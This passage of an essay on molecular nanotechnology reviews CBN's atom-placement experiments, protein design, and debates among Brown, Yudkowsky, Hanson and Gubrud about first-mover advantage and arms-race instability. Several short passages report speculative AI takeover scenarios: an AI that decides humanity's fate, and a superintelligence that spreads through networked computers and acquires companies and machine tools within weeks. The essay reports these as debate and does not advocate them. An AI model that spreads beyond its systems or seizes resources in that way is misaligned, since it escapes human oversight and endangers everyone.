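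The tool lets the experimenter choose where the carbon goes. In a related CBN experiment, reported in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) made the same carbon pairs without that control. They used electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon, but those molecules land at random.

The experiment that bears most directly on sticky fingers used bare silicon, without the protective layer of hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the same kind of tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Their calculations suggest that this happens because the bond between the carbon and the tool (5.21 electronvolts) is about as strong as the new bond between the carbon and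 the silicon (5.18), so the two are almost equally likely to break. The three bonds holding the silicon atom in the crystal are only 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts each and can break one after another. Because the results were so uncertain, the researchers could seldom plan more than about five steps in a row.

They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom beneath the carbon pair with another carbon, which raised the strength of that bond to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 trials at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers used it to cut a small L shape by removing about ten atoms. In another test, one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which they then picked up.

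*Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an essay from a cryonics newsletter, concludes that fat and sticky fingers turned out to be design problems in these limited systems. The experiments support this. The cage and the crystal kept the other atoms in place, so nobody had to hold each one separately. Whether the carbon came off depended on which bond was weakest, and the chemists could change that by changing the tool or the surface preparation, much as Drexler had told Smalley. All the experiments took place in a vacuum, without water.

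Smalley's prediction of a short list has held up better. So far, CBN's tools can remove hydrogen or silicon, and add a pair of carbon atoms to silicon or to carbon already there. The list is growing, and *Mechanosynthesis* reports from conference abstracts that the company is working on carbon groups that carry hydrogen. These groups have a distinct front and back, so the researchers will have to control each group's orientation as well as its position.

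All of these results come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps most of its data private. Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for molecular manufacturing for decades, are among the authors. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but the case would be stronger if an independent laboratory repeated the experiments. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the experiments, which are the kind of exploratory work the US National Research Council had recommended.

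### What protein design has achieved

The protein route has made much more progress than the microscope route, though not towards an assembler. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold can predict how most natural proteins fold, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. Designers can also start with a shape they want and find a sequence that will fold into it. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and AI has since made such work far quicker and more reliable. Designers can now make proteins that stick to a chosen target, lock together into cages, or speed up a chosen reaction. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind.

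A protein of the right shape is only a component. An assembler would have to repeat a cycle of movements, taking a new instruction each time and putting the next piece in a different place. AlphaFold mainly predicts the shape a protein settles into, and is much less informative about how it moves between shapes or how fast. The ribosome reads instructions, but it can only extend a chain. Nobody has designed a protein machine that can place a piece at any chosen point on a solid object.

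Proteins are also hundreds of times less stiff than diamond, so a long protein arm would stray much further out of position than a diamond arm of the same shape. A short arm, or one that gripped the workpiece close to the reaction, would stray less, but it would lose much of the reach that makes a general-purpose arm useful.

Nobody has shown how a protein machine would make the first stiff part for Drexler's second generation of machines, and better protein structure prediction does not supply the chemistry for it. Companies also have little commercial reason to look for a way, because those that can design proteins can already sell medicines and industrial enzymes, neither of which requires a molecular robot arm.

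### The distance left

CBN's tools are still far less reliable than an assembler would need. Its best tool has succeeded 163 times in a row, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Showing that errors were as rare as one in a million would take about three million consecutive successes. Placing carbon is less reliable, at 93 per cent a step, so a sequence of ten steps would succeed about half the time and a sequence of a hundred less than once in a thousand attempts. Inspecting and repairing each step would help a great deal, but the inspections would take time.

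Speed is probably the greater obstacle. Adding two atoms at a time, a machine would need 35 million operations to build Freitas's 70-million-atom assembler. The arm imagined in 1990 would finish in 35 seconds at a million operations a second, but a machine performing one operation a minute would take 67 years. CBN's researchers take a new image after each approach and often need several approaches to complete one transfer. Many probes could divide the work, but nobody has yet demonstrated even two probes building parts of the same object.

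Software could take over some of the aiming and inspection. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. Such a system could run overnight and learn from its failures. It could not extend the range of reactions by itself, because that would require new tools, which chemists or their software would have to design.

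CBN's tools also cannot make more tools. Chemists prepare the molecules in glass flasks and let them settle on the silicon as a vapour. Some land in the wrong position, so the researchers have to pick out the upright ones from images. Each molecule does one job. An assembler would have to empty a tool, refill it with raw material and use it again. CBN has not reported doing this, and none of its reactions so far could build the cage or the legs.

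This evidence is hard to turn into a date. Drexler's outer limit of 2036 is ten years away, and meeting it would require both reliability and speed to improve many thousandfold. Current methods look very unlikely to improve that much, though a faster method might replace them. In his 2003 open letter, Drexler reminded Smalley of his own earlier remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

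## How much of a lead would the first owner have?

The first owner of an assembler might have a long lead in manufacturing but almost none in weapons, because somebody would still have to design the weapons. An owner with tested designs for weapons, computers and better assemblers might leave even a close rival permanently behind. The lead would also depend on how much of their own machinery the assemblers could make and how much the owner would still have to buy.

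### The design bottleneck

Billy Brown, a contributor to the Extropians' mailing list, argued in December 1998 that design would hold the technology back long after construction had become easy. He thought that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle (Brown 1998). A week later he added that diamond parts might be simple repeating structures, but a designer of something like "utility fog", a proposed material made of tiny linked robots, would have to decide what to do with every atom. He estimated that this would take about 10^22 decisions per pound.

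The figure is too low, since a pound of carbon contains about 2 × 10^25 atoms, but it also exaggerates the design work. A chip designer lays out a memory cell once and copies it a billion times, and most of the atoms in a molecular machine would similarly sit in a regular crystal. The difficulty depends more on how many different parts there are and how many ways they can interfere with each other, so Brown's comparison with the shuttle is more persuasive than his count of atoms. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo reports a similar objection from Tim May, a former Intel physicist. Drexler had estimated how fast a machine could copy itself. May thought it much harder to design one that worked correctly in every physical state between raw material and finished gears, of which there might be trillions.

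Brown concluded that the first assembler would not lead to mature nanotechnology overnight. Construction would become more like writing software, Brown wrote, and complexity would choke even the computers of 2020. He expected something like the computer revolution, applied to all material goods. No small group would dominate it, because no single breakthrough would supply everything. A field that raced ahead of the others would eventually need an improvement in some unrelated technology and have to wait for it. Brown summed up the pace of research in a rough formula:

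progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources each researcher has, P is the number of researchers, I is their average intelligence, T is the current level of technology (since advanced technology is harder to improve), and C is the effort of communicating. An assembler would raise R for its owner, but the rest of the world would still have nearly all the researchers.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that people may solve the easier problems first, but he seems to have misread T, which already allows for problems getting harder. He also objected that much progress comes from people who are not researchers. This supports Brown's conclusion, because a group working alone would lose those people's contributions.

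By contrast, Eugene Leitl, also on the list, thought the second assembler would already be highly sophisticated, because people with design software would have explored the possibilities while they waited for the first (Leitl 1998). A small team, or one competent person, could then start a runaway cycle of improvement. Leitl suggested evolving the designs with software that would generate thousands of variants, simulate them all and breed from the best.

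Brown replied that this works for single molecules, which automated equipment can make and test by the thousand, but not for machines. Nobody could quickly simulate ten thousand versions of a new processor, and random changes to a chip would break it. Choosing the best design would also require elaborate tests for hidden bugs. Nanocomputers would help with the simulations, but somebody would have to build them first. The success of AI in protein design gives Leitl some support, but Brown was talking about whole machines.

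### Designs before the machine, or after it

In January 1999, Brown turned the argument into four forecast scenarios for the next century (Brown 1999). Three of them depend on whether automated engineering, by which he meant an AI that could turn a request into a design, arrives before, at the same time as, or after the first assembler.

| Scenario | Brown's assumptions | Outcome he expected |
|---|---|---|
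| 1. AI transcendence | People build an AI that can keep improving itself before they can do much to enhance human intelligence | The AI decides what happens to humanity |
| 2. Nanotech doomsday | Automated engineering arrives well before the assembler, as do fast enough computers | The first assembler overturns society at once; chaos and war probably follow, perhaps with no survivors |
| 3. Hard takeoff | Automated engineering and the assembler develop together, with fast computers ready years earlier | Nearly all technology improves as quickly as computers do; superintelligence arrives within ten years |
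| 4. Soft takeoff | Automated engineering is harder than the assembler, or the assembler arrives before fast computers, or both | The first machines are very specialised and take decades to mature |

He put his money on the third, with a side bet on the first.

The second scenario gives the first owner the biggest lead. According to Brown, it requires automated engineering to be very easy, molecular design to be manageable, computers to be very fast and the assembler itself to be hard to build. Finished designs would pile up during the delay. Building their own assembler would not be enough for rivals to catch up, because the leader would be making faster computers, which would design still faster ones. Rivals could close the gap only once the leader reached the limits of what is possible. Brown doubted that the assembler would be so hard to build, since he saw no obvious barrier that could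 delay it for decades.

But rivals could also accumulate designs. If several states had similar software, they would have similar plans, and the leader would be ahead only by the time between the first assembler and the second. Brown guessed that this would be a few weeks and thought it would be enough. When Anders Sandberg, another contributor, asked what he was assuming, Brown answered that he did not think the scenario was the most likely one, because automated engineering was not progressing very quickly. His estimate must have assumed very fast copying, because the leader would need a doubling time of less than six hours to turn a single assembler into a million tonnes of machinery in three weeks.

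Yudkowsky (1999) agreed that the order of arrival mattered but swapped the outcomes of the second and third scenarios. He argued that primitive nanotechnology would lead to unstable competition and wars fought with underdeveloped weapons, whereas a state that suddenly had the mature technology could take over the world "without much fuss". He added that, unfortunately, he expected the technology to start out primitive.

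Brown largely conceded. He now described a danger zone between slow and fast progress. If progress were slow, governments would have time to adapt, and if it were very fast, nobody could threaten the leader. In between, institutions could not keep up but rivals could still threaten the leader, and frightened governments might do something cataclysmic, so a moderate lead would be the most dangerous. Brown still thought an instant jump to mature nanotechnology improbable, because the computers needed to design it would require either primitive nanotechnology or many decades of ordinary chip-making. And if automated engineering were easy enough for such a jump, a seed AI should be feasible as well, which would lead back to the first scenario.

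Dan Clemmensen (1999) went further, calling nanotechnology without superintelligence "essentially impossible" and asking why anyone would bother discussing attack and defence. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he had allowed that an assembler might come first and set off the singularity by supplying enormous computing power. But he thought it likelier that a superintelligence would emerge from people and software working together over the internet. It would spread through the network's computers within hours, acquire companies and machine tools within three weeks at most, and only then make assemblers. On this view, the superintelligence would have the lead, and no state would ever be in the position Drexler described.

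Brown thought people could build an assembler without help from AI and, with a lot of engineering, use it to make drugs, new materials and computer chips. But each product would need its own design. Brown wrote that a diamond shovel would be easy, but a robot that could build nuclear weapons would take a research project costing billions of dollars. Early military nanotechnology would therefore be expensive, and competition over it would look like an ordinary arms race. As AI improved, he expected design costs to fall from billions to nothing, over anything from a few minutes to a few decades.

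Brown and Clemmensen disagreed less than they seemed to, because Brown also thought that software able to carry out any order would need most of the abilities of a mind. His example was telling a computer to collect two million comets and throw them at the Earth. The computer would have to invent spacecraft, power systems and construction robots, coordinate them all, and solve any problems that came up, which is the work of an entire engineering and construction team. If so, complete automated engineering is hard to distinguish from human-level AI. AI has since advanced much further than the assembler, so events look closer to Brown's first two scenarios than to the one he bet on.

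### A factory that absorbs its supply chain

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008 with "Total Nano Domination", an essay later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began by asking why, when engineers use computers to design better computers, no company or country with an early lead kept pulling further ahead for long.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that computer developers depend on everybody else. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. But a team like his has to buy its chips and electricity from other companies. However good its software gets, it improves only the work the team does itself and cannot make those supplies cheaper.

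A nanofactory could do nearly all the work itself, including making its own machinery and the solar cells to power it. Since atoms of the same kind are identical, its surroundings would in effect supply unlimited perfect spare parts. Each improvement would make the next one cheaper, and the owner's gains would compound without outside help. A group that owned one could grow independently of the world economy and eventually outgrow it.

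Yudkowsky compared nanofactories with computers by imagining each sent into the past. If someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because the Soviets would have no chip factories to make more. A nanofactory sent back with a library of designs might be enough. The library matters because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, an owner who failed would fail for lack of new designs, or of the ability to apply existing ones fast enough, not for lack of factories.

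He then raised several difficulties for his own argument. Suppose a hundred groups are trying to build self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the others. That group could soon have many machines, but it would still need weapons or a surveillance system to govern anyone. Unless somebody had already published fully debugged designs for these, a week might be far too short.

Debugging worried him more than manufacturing. He thought the assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems* were properly cautious, except for the assumption that a failed component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. In CBN's experiments on bare silicon, a failed step often damaged the surface for the next one, a small example of a failure with side effects.

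His other difficulty was that machines can be partly self-replicating. A factory might make 25, 50 or 90 per cent of itself, or 99 per cent and still need an expensive computer chip. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, none would suddenly be the only one with self-replication. By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from materials in the environment, many others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared feedstock. Those countries would also still have their old nuclear missiles, which could deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

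An invented example shows why the last few parts matter. Suppose a country can import only one tonne of parts a day. If its machines make 90 per cent of themselves by weight, each tonne of new machinery uses 0.1 tonnes of imports, so the country can add 10 tonnes a day. At 99 per cent it can add 100 tonnes a day, and at 99.9 per cent 1,000. In general, machines that make a fraction *f* of themselves allow 1/(1 − *f*) tonnes of new machinery for each tonne imported.

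Growth of this kind is linear. A country at 99 per cent would need about 27 years to build a million tonnes, and a country at 90 per cent about 274 years. The first would always build ten times as fast as the second. Exponential growth could begin only once the machines also made the last imported parts.

The illustration weakens Yudkowsky's reassurance somewhat. Self-sufficiency might increase gradually while the growth it allows changes abruptly at the end. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 tonnes of machinery and are 99 per cent self-sufficient, and one of them replaces its last imports and starts doubling its stock every week. It would pass a million tonnes in just under seven weeks, while its rival would still have less than 15,000. Slow progress towards self-sufficiency would give the rival plenty of warning and a respectable industry, but it might not remove the advantage of finishing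 first.

Fixed imports are a strong assumption. A country could buy more parts or stockpile them. At 99 per cent, 1,000 tonnes of stored parts would be enough for 100,000 tonnes of machinery. The leader could buy as many ordinary motors as it needed, so it would gain little by making its own. But if the missing part were an advanced chip that only one or two companies made, those companies or their governments could hold the leader back.

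After weighing these difficulties, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no state or company gaining a sudden advantage. He still expected the resulting world to be less stable. Today, a battery that is 50 per cent better in the laboratory usually never reaches the market, because commercial production is too difficult or expensive. If every country had nanofactories, a defence chief might have five minutes before a rival's weapons all contained the new battery. A lead of minutes could then matter as much as a lead of years does now, and more so if fast uploads were doing the research.

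### Hanson's case for a slower, more connected world

Hanson had been arguing against sudden change since the 1990s. Clemmensen asked what could limit how fast nanotechnology improved when it would obviously help to produce better nanotechnology. Hanson (1996) answered that feedback implies change at some speed, but not necessarily a high one. He argued that people would still have to imagine, design, test, tune and market each product, and that the machines were very complex.

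He also complained that enthusiasts treated many separate assumptions as one. *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* (Hanson, 1996) separates the assumptions behind the idea that everyone would soon live off a small plot of land with a machine that made everything. The machine would have to break down ordinary material, scan objects, plan their construction, and retool and repair itself. Free designs would have to be nearly as good as private ones, local production nearly as efficient as distant specialised production, and land cheap to protect and available to most people. Hanson had little doubt that such a machine would eventually be possible, but asked how likely it was that all the other conditions would hold too. Seven independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance, would all hold only about 21 per cent of the time. The real conditions are not independent, since very good AI would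 help with several at once, but a long chain of assumptions can still be unlikely even when each one is likely.

Hanson expected modest gains partly because of economic statistics. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) puts manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the physical capital used in it at about 5 per cent. Control over atoms would directly make only that capital cheap. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the world economy, which Hanson said doubled every fifteen years, would gain the equivalent of about one year's growth. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, which would take AI far beyond anything available when he wrote.

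This calculation is a better guide to household incomes than to a military race. Armed forces buy many manufactured goods, and a government that could make them at a thousandth of the price would buy far more. But Hanson's broader argument also applies to armies. He wrote that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and that futurists keep imagining groups that can do without it, perhaps because humans evolved in small self-sufficient tribes. He argued that isolated groups become more capable over time, but less so than groups that trade. A small group could take over only if it could advance some powerful technology entirely through its own efforts, and no such technology had yet appeared. In a message to the list that September, Hanson (1999) said he found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small laboratory would take over.

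His most systematic treatment is Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, which adds one economic assumption at a time:

1. Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This alone might bring new products such as cheaper computers and tiny medical implants.
2. General-purpose factories replace most specialised ones. General-purpose computers displaced most specialised signal processors in this way, though the specialised devices were faster and used less energy, because mass production made computers cheap and programming them was easier than designing a new device.
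3. Small general factories in or near homes take over most manufacturing. They would have to diagnose and repair their own faults almost without human help.
4. These factories become so cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. Design, marketing and regulation then make up most of the cost of a product.
5. A factory can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson considered the milder scenarios more likely, but he accepted that self-copying could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how much production cost just beforehand. If rivals already had cheap, nearly self-sufficient factories, the last step to full self-copying would save them little. An earlier draft, *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson, 2003), made the suddenness depend only on copying time. The later version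 also made it depend on the length of the first group's lead and the availability of designs that could exploit the new machines, which brought Hanson close to Brown and Yudkowsky's position.

A state trying to dominate its rivals could skip some of the five steps. For example, it would not need a factory in every home if it could fill one guarded site with self-copying machines. Hanson's doubts about local production matter to the military argument only where they suggest that such a site would be inefficient.

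"Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson's 2008 essay in his book with Yudkowsky, gives several reasons to doubt that nanotechnology would make all production local. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and personal computers won. Hanson thought nanotechnology enthusiasts had overgeneralized from this and now expected everything to become personal and local. But no general law makes production more local. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume while its cost grows roughly with its surface area, so a plant with ten times the output costs less than five times as much. Big plants can also be built close to their raw materials. Small plants save on transport, deliver faster and offer more variety.

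It is unclear how far the rule about volume and surface would apply to a nanofactory, which might grow by adding identical modules. Hanson's point about know-how applies more widely. Manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, and they depend on skilled workers because they haven't worked out how to replace them. A group that cut itself off would have to rediscover much that its former suppliers had never written down. But Hanson also noted that countries sometimes favour local production for political reasons, to avoid depending on foreigners, and a government in an arms race might willingly pay extra for independence.

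Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He expected automation to spread gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems needed no operator. On local production, he pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to current circumstances, and nobody knew which way future circumstances would push them. Different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another.

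### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky part

They disagreed less about nanotechnology than the title "Total Nano Domination" suggests. Both expected design to be hard and automation to be gradual, and thought fast self-copying could be destabilising. In a comment in the same book, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can take everything even if nobody shares. With the second, one participant will pull ahead through compound growth unless the leaders share their advances. With the third, one participant may be able to take over whether or not the leaders share. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second group and AI in the third.

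Hanson was not persuaded that a leader who shared nothing would outgrow everyone else. He thought almost any technology could set off a fight for everything if enough people expected one, and that anyone who thought a particular technology far more dangerous in this way than all earlier ones needed a very good argument. By default, he expected a connected world to out-invent an isolated group. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the group's ability to reinvest all its gains in itself.

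The size of the lead largely depends on whether machinery or design would limit the leader. If design did, Hanson would probably be right, because the rest of the world would have far more engineers and could share their work. But a leader with good enough automated design software could turn extra nanocomputers into extra designs, so that a lead in machinery would become a lead in everything else. This could happen even if other countries had such software, as long as the leader had far more computers to run it on.

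Some of the evidence could arrive before anyone builds an assembler. If molecular machines designed on a computer usually worked the first time somebody built them, the first owner could quickly put a library of advance designs to use. If most of them needed repeated testing and repair, rivals would have time to respond. It would also help to know which parts the machines still could not make as they became more self-sufficient, how many suppliers could provide those parts, and how far behind the second-best group was. Evidence about trade would bear most directly on Hanson's view. He would look right if companies with increasingly general factories kept buying from specialists. Yudkowsky would look right if those companies brought more of the work in-house and improved faster as a result.

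Very little of this evidence exists yet, since even CBN's equipment cannot make any of its own tools.

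## Would rival nanotechnology powers deter each other or fight?

Drexler worried about a leading force with no equals. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland expected several states to acquire assemblers at about the same time, and thought this would also be dangerous. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because neither superpower could hope to win by striking first. Gubrud argued that roughly equal powers with self-replicating factories might not reach a stalemate, because each would gain by arming before the other and, once both were heavily armed, by attacking first.

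### Why nobody would be far ahead

In 1997, universities and companies all over the world were doing research that might lead to assemblers. Gubrud wrote that no country was ahead, because nobody was close to building one and no race had begun. He expected a race to start when assemblers seemed about five years' effort away. The United States, Japan and Europe would be the main competitors, and Russia, China, India and Israel would probably join in.

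He expected rival countries to succeed at nearly the same time because developing a technology early costs far more. A country might have to outspend its rivals heavily to gain a lead of a few years, while a country that could not afford a Manhattan Project might still succeed soon afterwards. He doubted that any government would pay for such a lead without an obvious enemy. A government that did would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors down or to face them as equals.

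But a lead of even one year would be enormous if machinery doubled every day. Whether rivals stay nearly equal therefore depends on the leader's restraint as well as on their own speed. Gubrud gave two reasons to expect restraint. Nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and even then he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal.

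CBN's lead in positional chemistry suggests that progress has been less evenly spread than Gubrud expected, but it is weak evidence about which state would develop molecular nanotechnology first.

### Sixteen to one in an hour

Cold War strategists distinguished arms-race stability from crisis stability. An arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by building faster, because the other will match it and a slight lead makes little difference. A crisis is stable if neither side can gain much by moving first, whether by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, explains in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) that in an unstable crisis, a state that fears a successful surprise attack is under pressure to attack first.

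Gubrud thought self-replicating production would almost certainly make an arms race between equals unstable. In his scenario, a state's first machines copy themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, until they run short of matter or energy some hours later. They then build a second set of machines, which make the weapons. The build-up might take as little as a day.

A state that starts one generation late has half as much machinery as its rival. At fifteen minutes a generation, a state that starts an hour late is four generations behind and outnumbered sixteen to one (2^4). The ratio stays the same while both sides keep doubling, and shrinks only when the leader reaches its resource limits. If both sides have the same limits, the follower then has a sixteenth as much machinery and catches up an hour later. The leader can foresee this, so it has a reason to use its advantage before losing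 it. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

In his book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann credits Gubrud with naming this problem "early advantage instability". But Altmann doubts that anyone could arm within hours or days when the technology was new, since engineers would still be learning how to use and improve it. He finds such speed conceivable later, and warns that a determined military effort might produce some weapons quickly even at the start. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, expected a build-up to take weeks or months and feared that such arms races could break out regularly around the world.

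The danger depends on how long a state takes to notice and respond, compared with the doubling time. The table shows how much more machinery the leader has while both sides are still doubling theirs.

| Doubling time | One hour's head start | One day's head start | One week's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Leader reaches its limits first | Leader reaches its limits first |
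| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 1 week | 1.004 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 month | 1.001 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

A government that responded within a day would be only about 10 per cent behind if the doubling time were a week, and it would have time to consult its allies and telephone its rival. If the doubling time were fifteen minutes, it might be hopelessly behind before its ministers had met.

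Limits on energy would also help the follower. Suppose two states each have ten gigawatts to spare and machinery that doubles every hour, as in the earlier example, and one starts an hour late. The leader has twice as much machinery as the follower until it reaches about 360 tonnes, when it is using all its spare power. From then on it adds the same amount every hour, and ten hours later it has only 10 per cent more machinery than the follower. This example assumes that neither state can quickly build more power stations, but assemblers might make that possible.

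Real rivals would not be exactly equal, since one would have faster replicators, better computers or more territory. Gubrud thought the weaker side might start building early and in secret to compensate, while an established power might attack a rival that was catching up. He also doubted that states could remain lightly armed for long when they could cheaply build hundreds or thousands of times as many weapons. If one state made a small, cautious increase, the others would respond, and their neighbours without the technology would see the threat double repeatedly.

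### Forces in close contact

The build-up would also create reasons to strike first. Gubrud's clearest examples are the oceans and space, where no border separates the two sides and large numbers of their small machines would mingle. An attacker could order all of its machines to strike at the same moment. Warnings between the victim's machines could travel no faster than light, and in practice would be slower.

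This danger grows as the forces grow. If both sides put a thousand times as many machines into the same volume of sea, each machine's nearest enemy is on average ten times closer, and the victim of an attack has correspondingly less time to react. Missile forces on either side of a land border would also have very short warning times, but these would not keep shrinking as the number of missiles rose.

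During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because an attacker could not find them all. Gubrud expected an arms build-up to fill the seas with swarms of tiny sensors, so that nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide.

However, destroying an enemy's machines at sea or in orbit would not necessarily win the war, because the enemy would still have its factories and weapons at home, and perhaps nuclear missiles. Gubrud considered whether commanders might fight only in the disputed areas and leave each other's populations alone, but he thought a confrontation on that scale would more likely turn into a general war.

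### What happens to nuclear deterrence

Gubrud limited his argument about first strikes to a purely military point of view, without a "balance of terror" to restrain the two sides. Nuclear weapons already provide such a balance, so whether his argument applies depends largely on whether that balance would survive the arrival of nanotechnology.

Nuclear deterrence works if an attacker expects enough of its enemy's warheads to survive a first strike, get through its defences and do more damage than it can bear. Gubrud thought advanced nanotechnology might eventually change all three expectations. Tiny machines might secretly enter a country and disable its weapons before launch. Cheap interceptors, built in almost any number, might stop many of the remaining missiles. Deep shelters might protect the whole population, and assemblers might dig them within days during a crisis.

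Such preparations could cause a crisis even if nobody intended to attack. A nuclear power that started digging shelters for all its citizens would appear to be preparing for war. Gubrud suggested that a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters at any time and so set an example that the nuclear powers would find hard not to follow. Secret machines would also blur the line between spying and war. Governments have usually tolerated spies in peacetime, but a government that found such machines near its missiles might take them as the last warning before it lost its deterrent.

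Altmann doubts that the shelters and interceptors would work as Gubrud describes. The defence has the harder task, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. Gubrud acknowledged this and pointed out that these scenarios assume one side has advanced rapidly while the other has made no progress. A nuclear power that saw the threat coming could hide its weapons better, design missiles to get past the new defences, or build more missiles.

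He thought building more warheads would be quite feasible. With conventional technology, China or India could have tens of thousands in about ten years, and the United States could have hundreds of thousands. He found it easy to imagine millions with nanotechnology. Nuclear powers losing the race for assemblers would have the strongest reason to build more. Their larger arsenals might prolong deterrence, but any war would be far worse. Altmann adds that a state afraid of losing its ability to retaliate has a motive to use its weapons early, which makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

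Gubrud's conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" is therefore stronger than his argument supports. He shows how a nuclear power might lose its deterrent if it did nothing, but not that one rival could disarm another that was watching it closely and had similar technology. As long as some warheads could survive an attack and reach their targets, nuclear states would probably still deter each other, though with less time to think and more warheads on both sides.

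### Less trade and more to fight over

Rivals who depend on each other's goods have a reason to stay at peace. Gubrud expected assemblers to largely remove this reason, because countries would make what they needed from local materials. He also expected wage labour and global markets to become less central to the economy. People without work might turn to demagogues. Poor countries that had lived by selling labour or raw materials would depend on the leading powers for technology, and those powers could demand political obedience in return.

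Gubrud thought that within a few years of their invention, assemblers would make it possible to exploit the deep oceans, Antarctica and space on a large scale. Some countries would want to divide the resources fairly, while others would claim whatever they reached first, perhaps using weapons to back their claims. He considered this the issue most likely to set even friendly democracies against each other.

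In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder, a co-founder of the think tank the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, combined the economic and nuclear arguments. He believed that mutually assured destruction and trade had prevented a third world war, and that nanotechnology threatened both. He thought that many more countries might have nanotechnology than had nuclear weapons, and that they would find it nearly impossible to know how well armed their neighbours were. This uncertainty might make them cautious, or it might tempt them to attack before a neighbour grew stronger.

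Vandermolen similarly wondered whether trade would still keep the peace, and thought more countries might choose isolation. He gave the example of China's trade with the American retailer Wal-Mart, which bought over $18 billion worth of Chinese goods in 2004 but might one day make its own.

The economic argument is weaker than the military one. If Hanson is right that isolated groups fall behind connected ones, countries would keep exchanging designs and expertise even if they shipped fewer goods, and they would still lose this exchange in a war. Trade also doesn't always prevent war, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914. The argument about new resources requires only that assemblers make disputed places worth having before governments have agreed who owns them, whether or not trade collapses.

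### The same danger without assemblers

Gubrud thought that "advanced artificial general intelligence" could lead to much the same instability even if assemblers proved impossible. His paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the term, by which he meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

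Gubrud thought that a shortage of people, not materials, had limited military production during the Cold War. If machines could run the mines, factories and armies, a government could order a build-up without delay or resistance. He pointed out that a fully automated production system could replicate itself, because it can make all the parts of another one.

Gubrud accepted that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers. If automated industry took a year to double, an hour's delay would hardly matter in his calculation. The AI route would therefore produce a slower arms race, though AI might still leave commanders less time to make decisions in a crisis. His worst case was assemblers arriving after advanced AI, because the AI could turn the breakthrough into finished weapons before governments had adjusted. He thought the world would have a better chance to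 get used to assemblers if they came early.

### Agreements, inspections and restraint

Gubrud saw an opportunity for arms control in the quantity of weapons that made a build-up so dangerous, because a state could hide a new design but would struggle to hide millions of tonnes of machinery. He proposed that governments promise not to mass-produce such weapons or prepare the facilities to do so, and let their treaty partners monitor their territory. He wanted them to agree on this before a confrontation began, because threats would probably cause states to abandon a weak treaty. He also wanted to ban weapons in space and attacks on satellites, and to settle early who owned the resources of the oceans and space.

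Monitoring would work best while assemblers were still slow and needed special tanks or unusual raw materials, which inspectors could look for. Gubrud expected later machines to build whatever facilities they needed. At that stage, a country that inspectors found to have no weapons could have them two days later.

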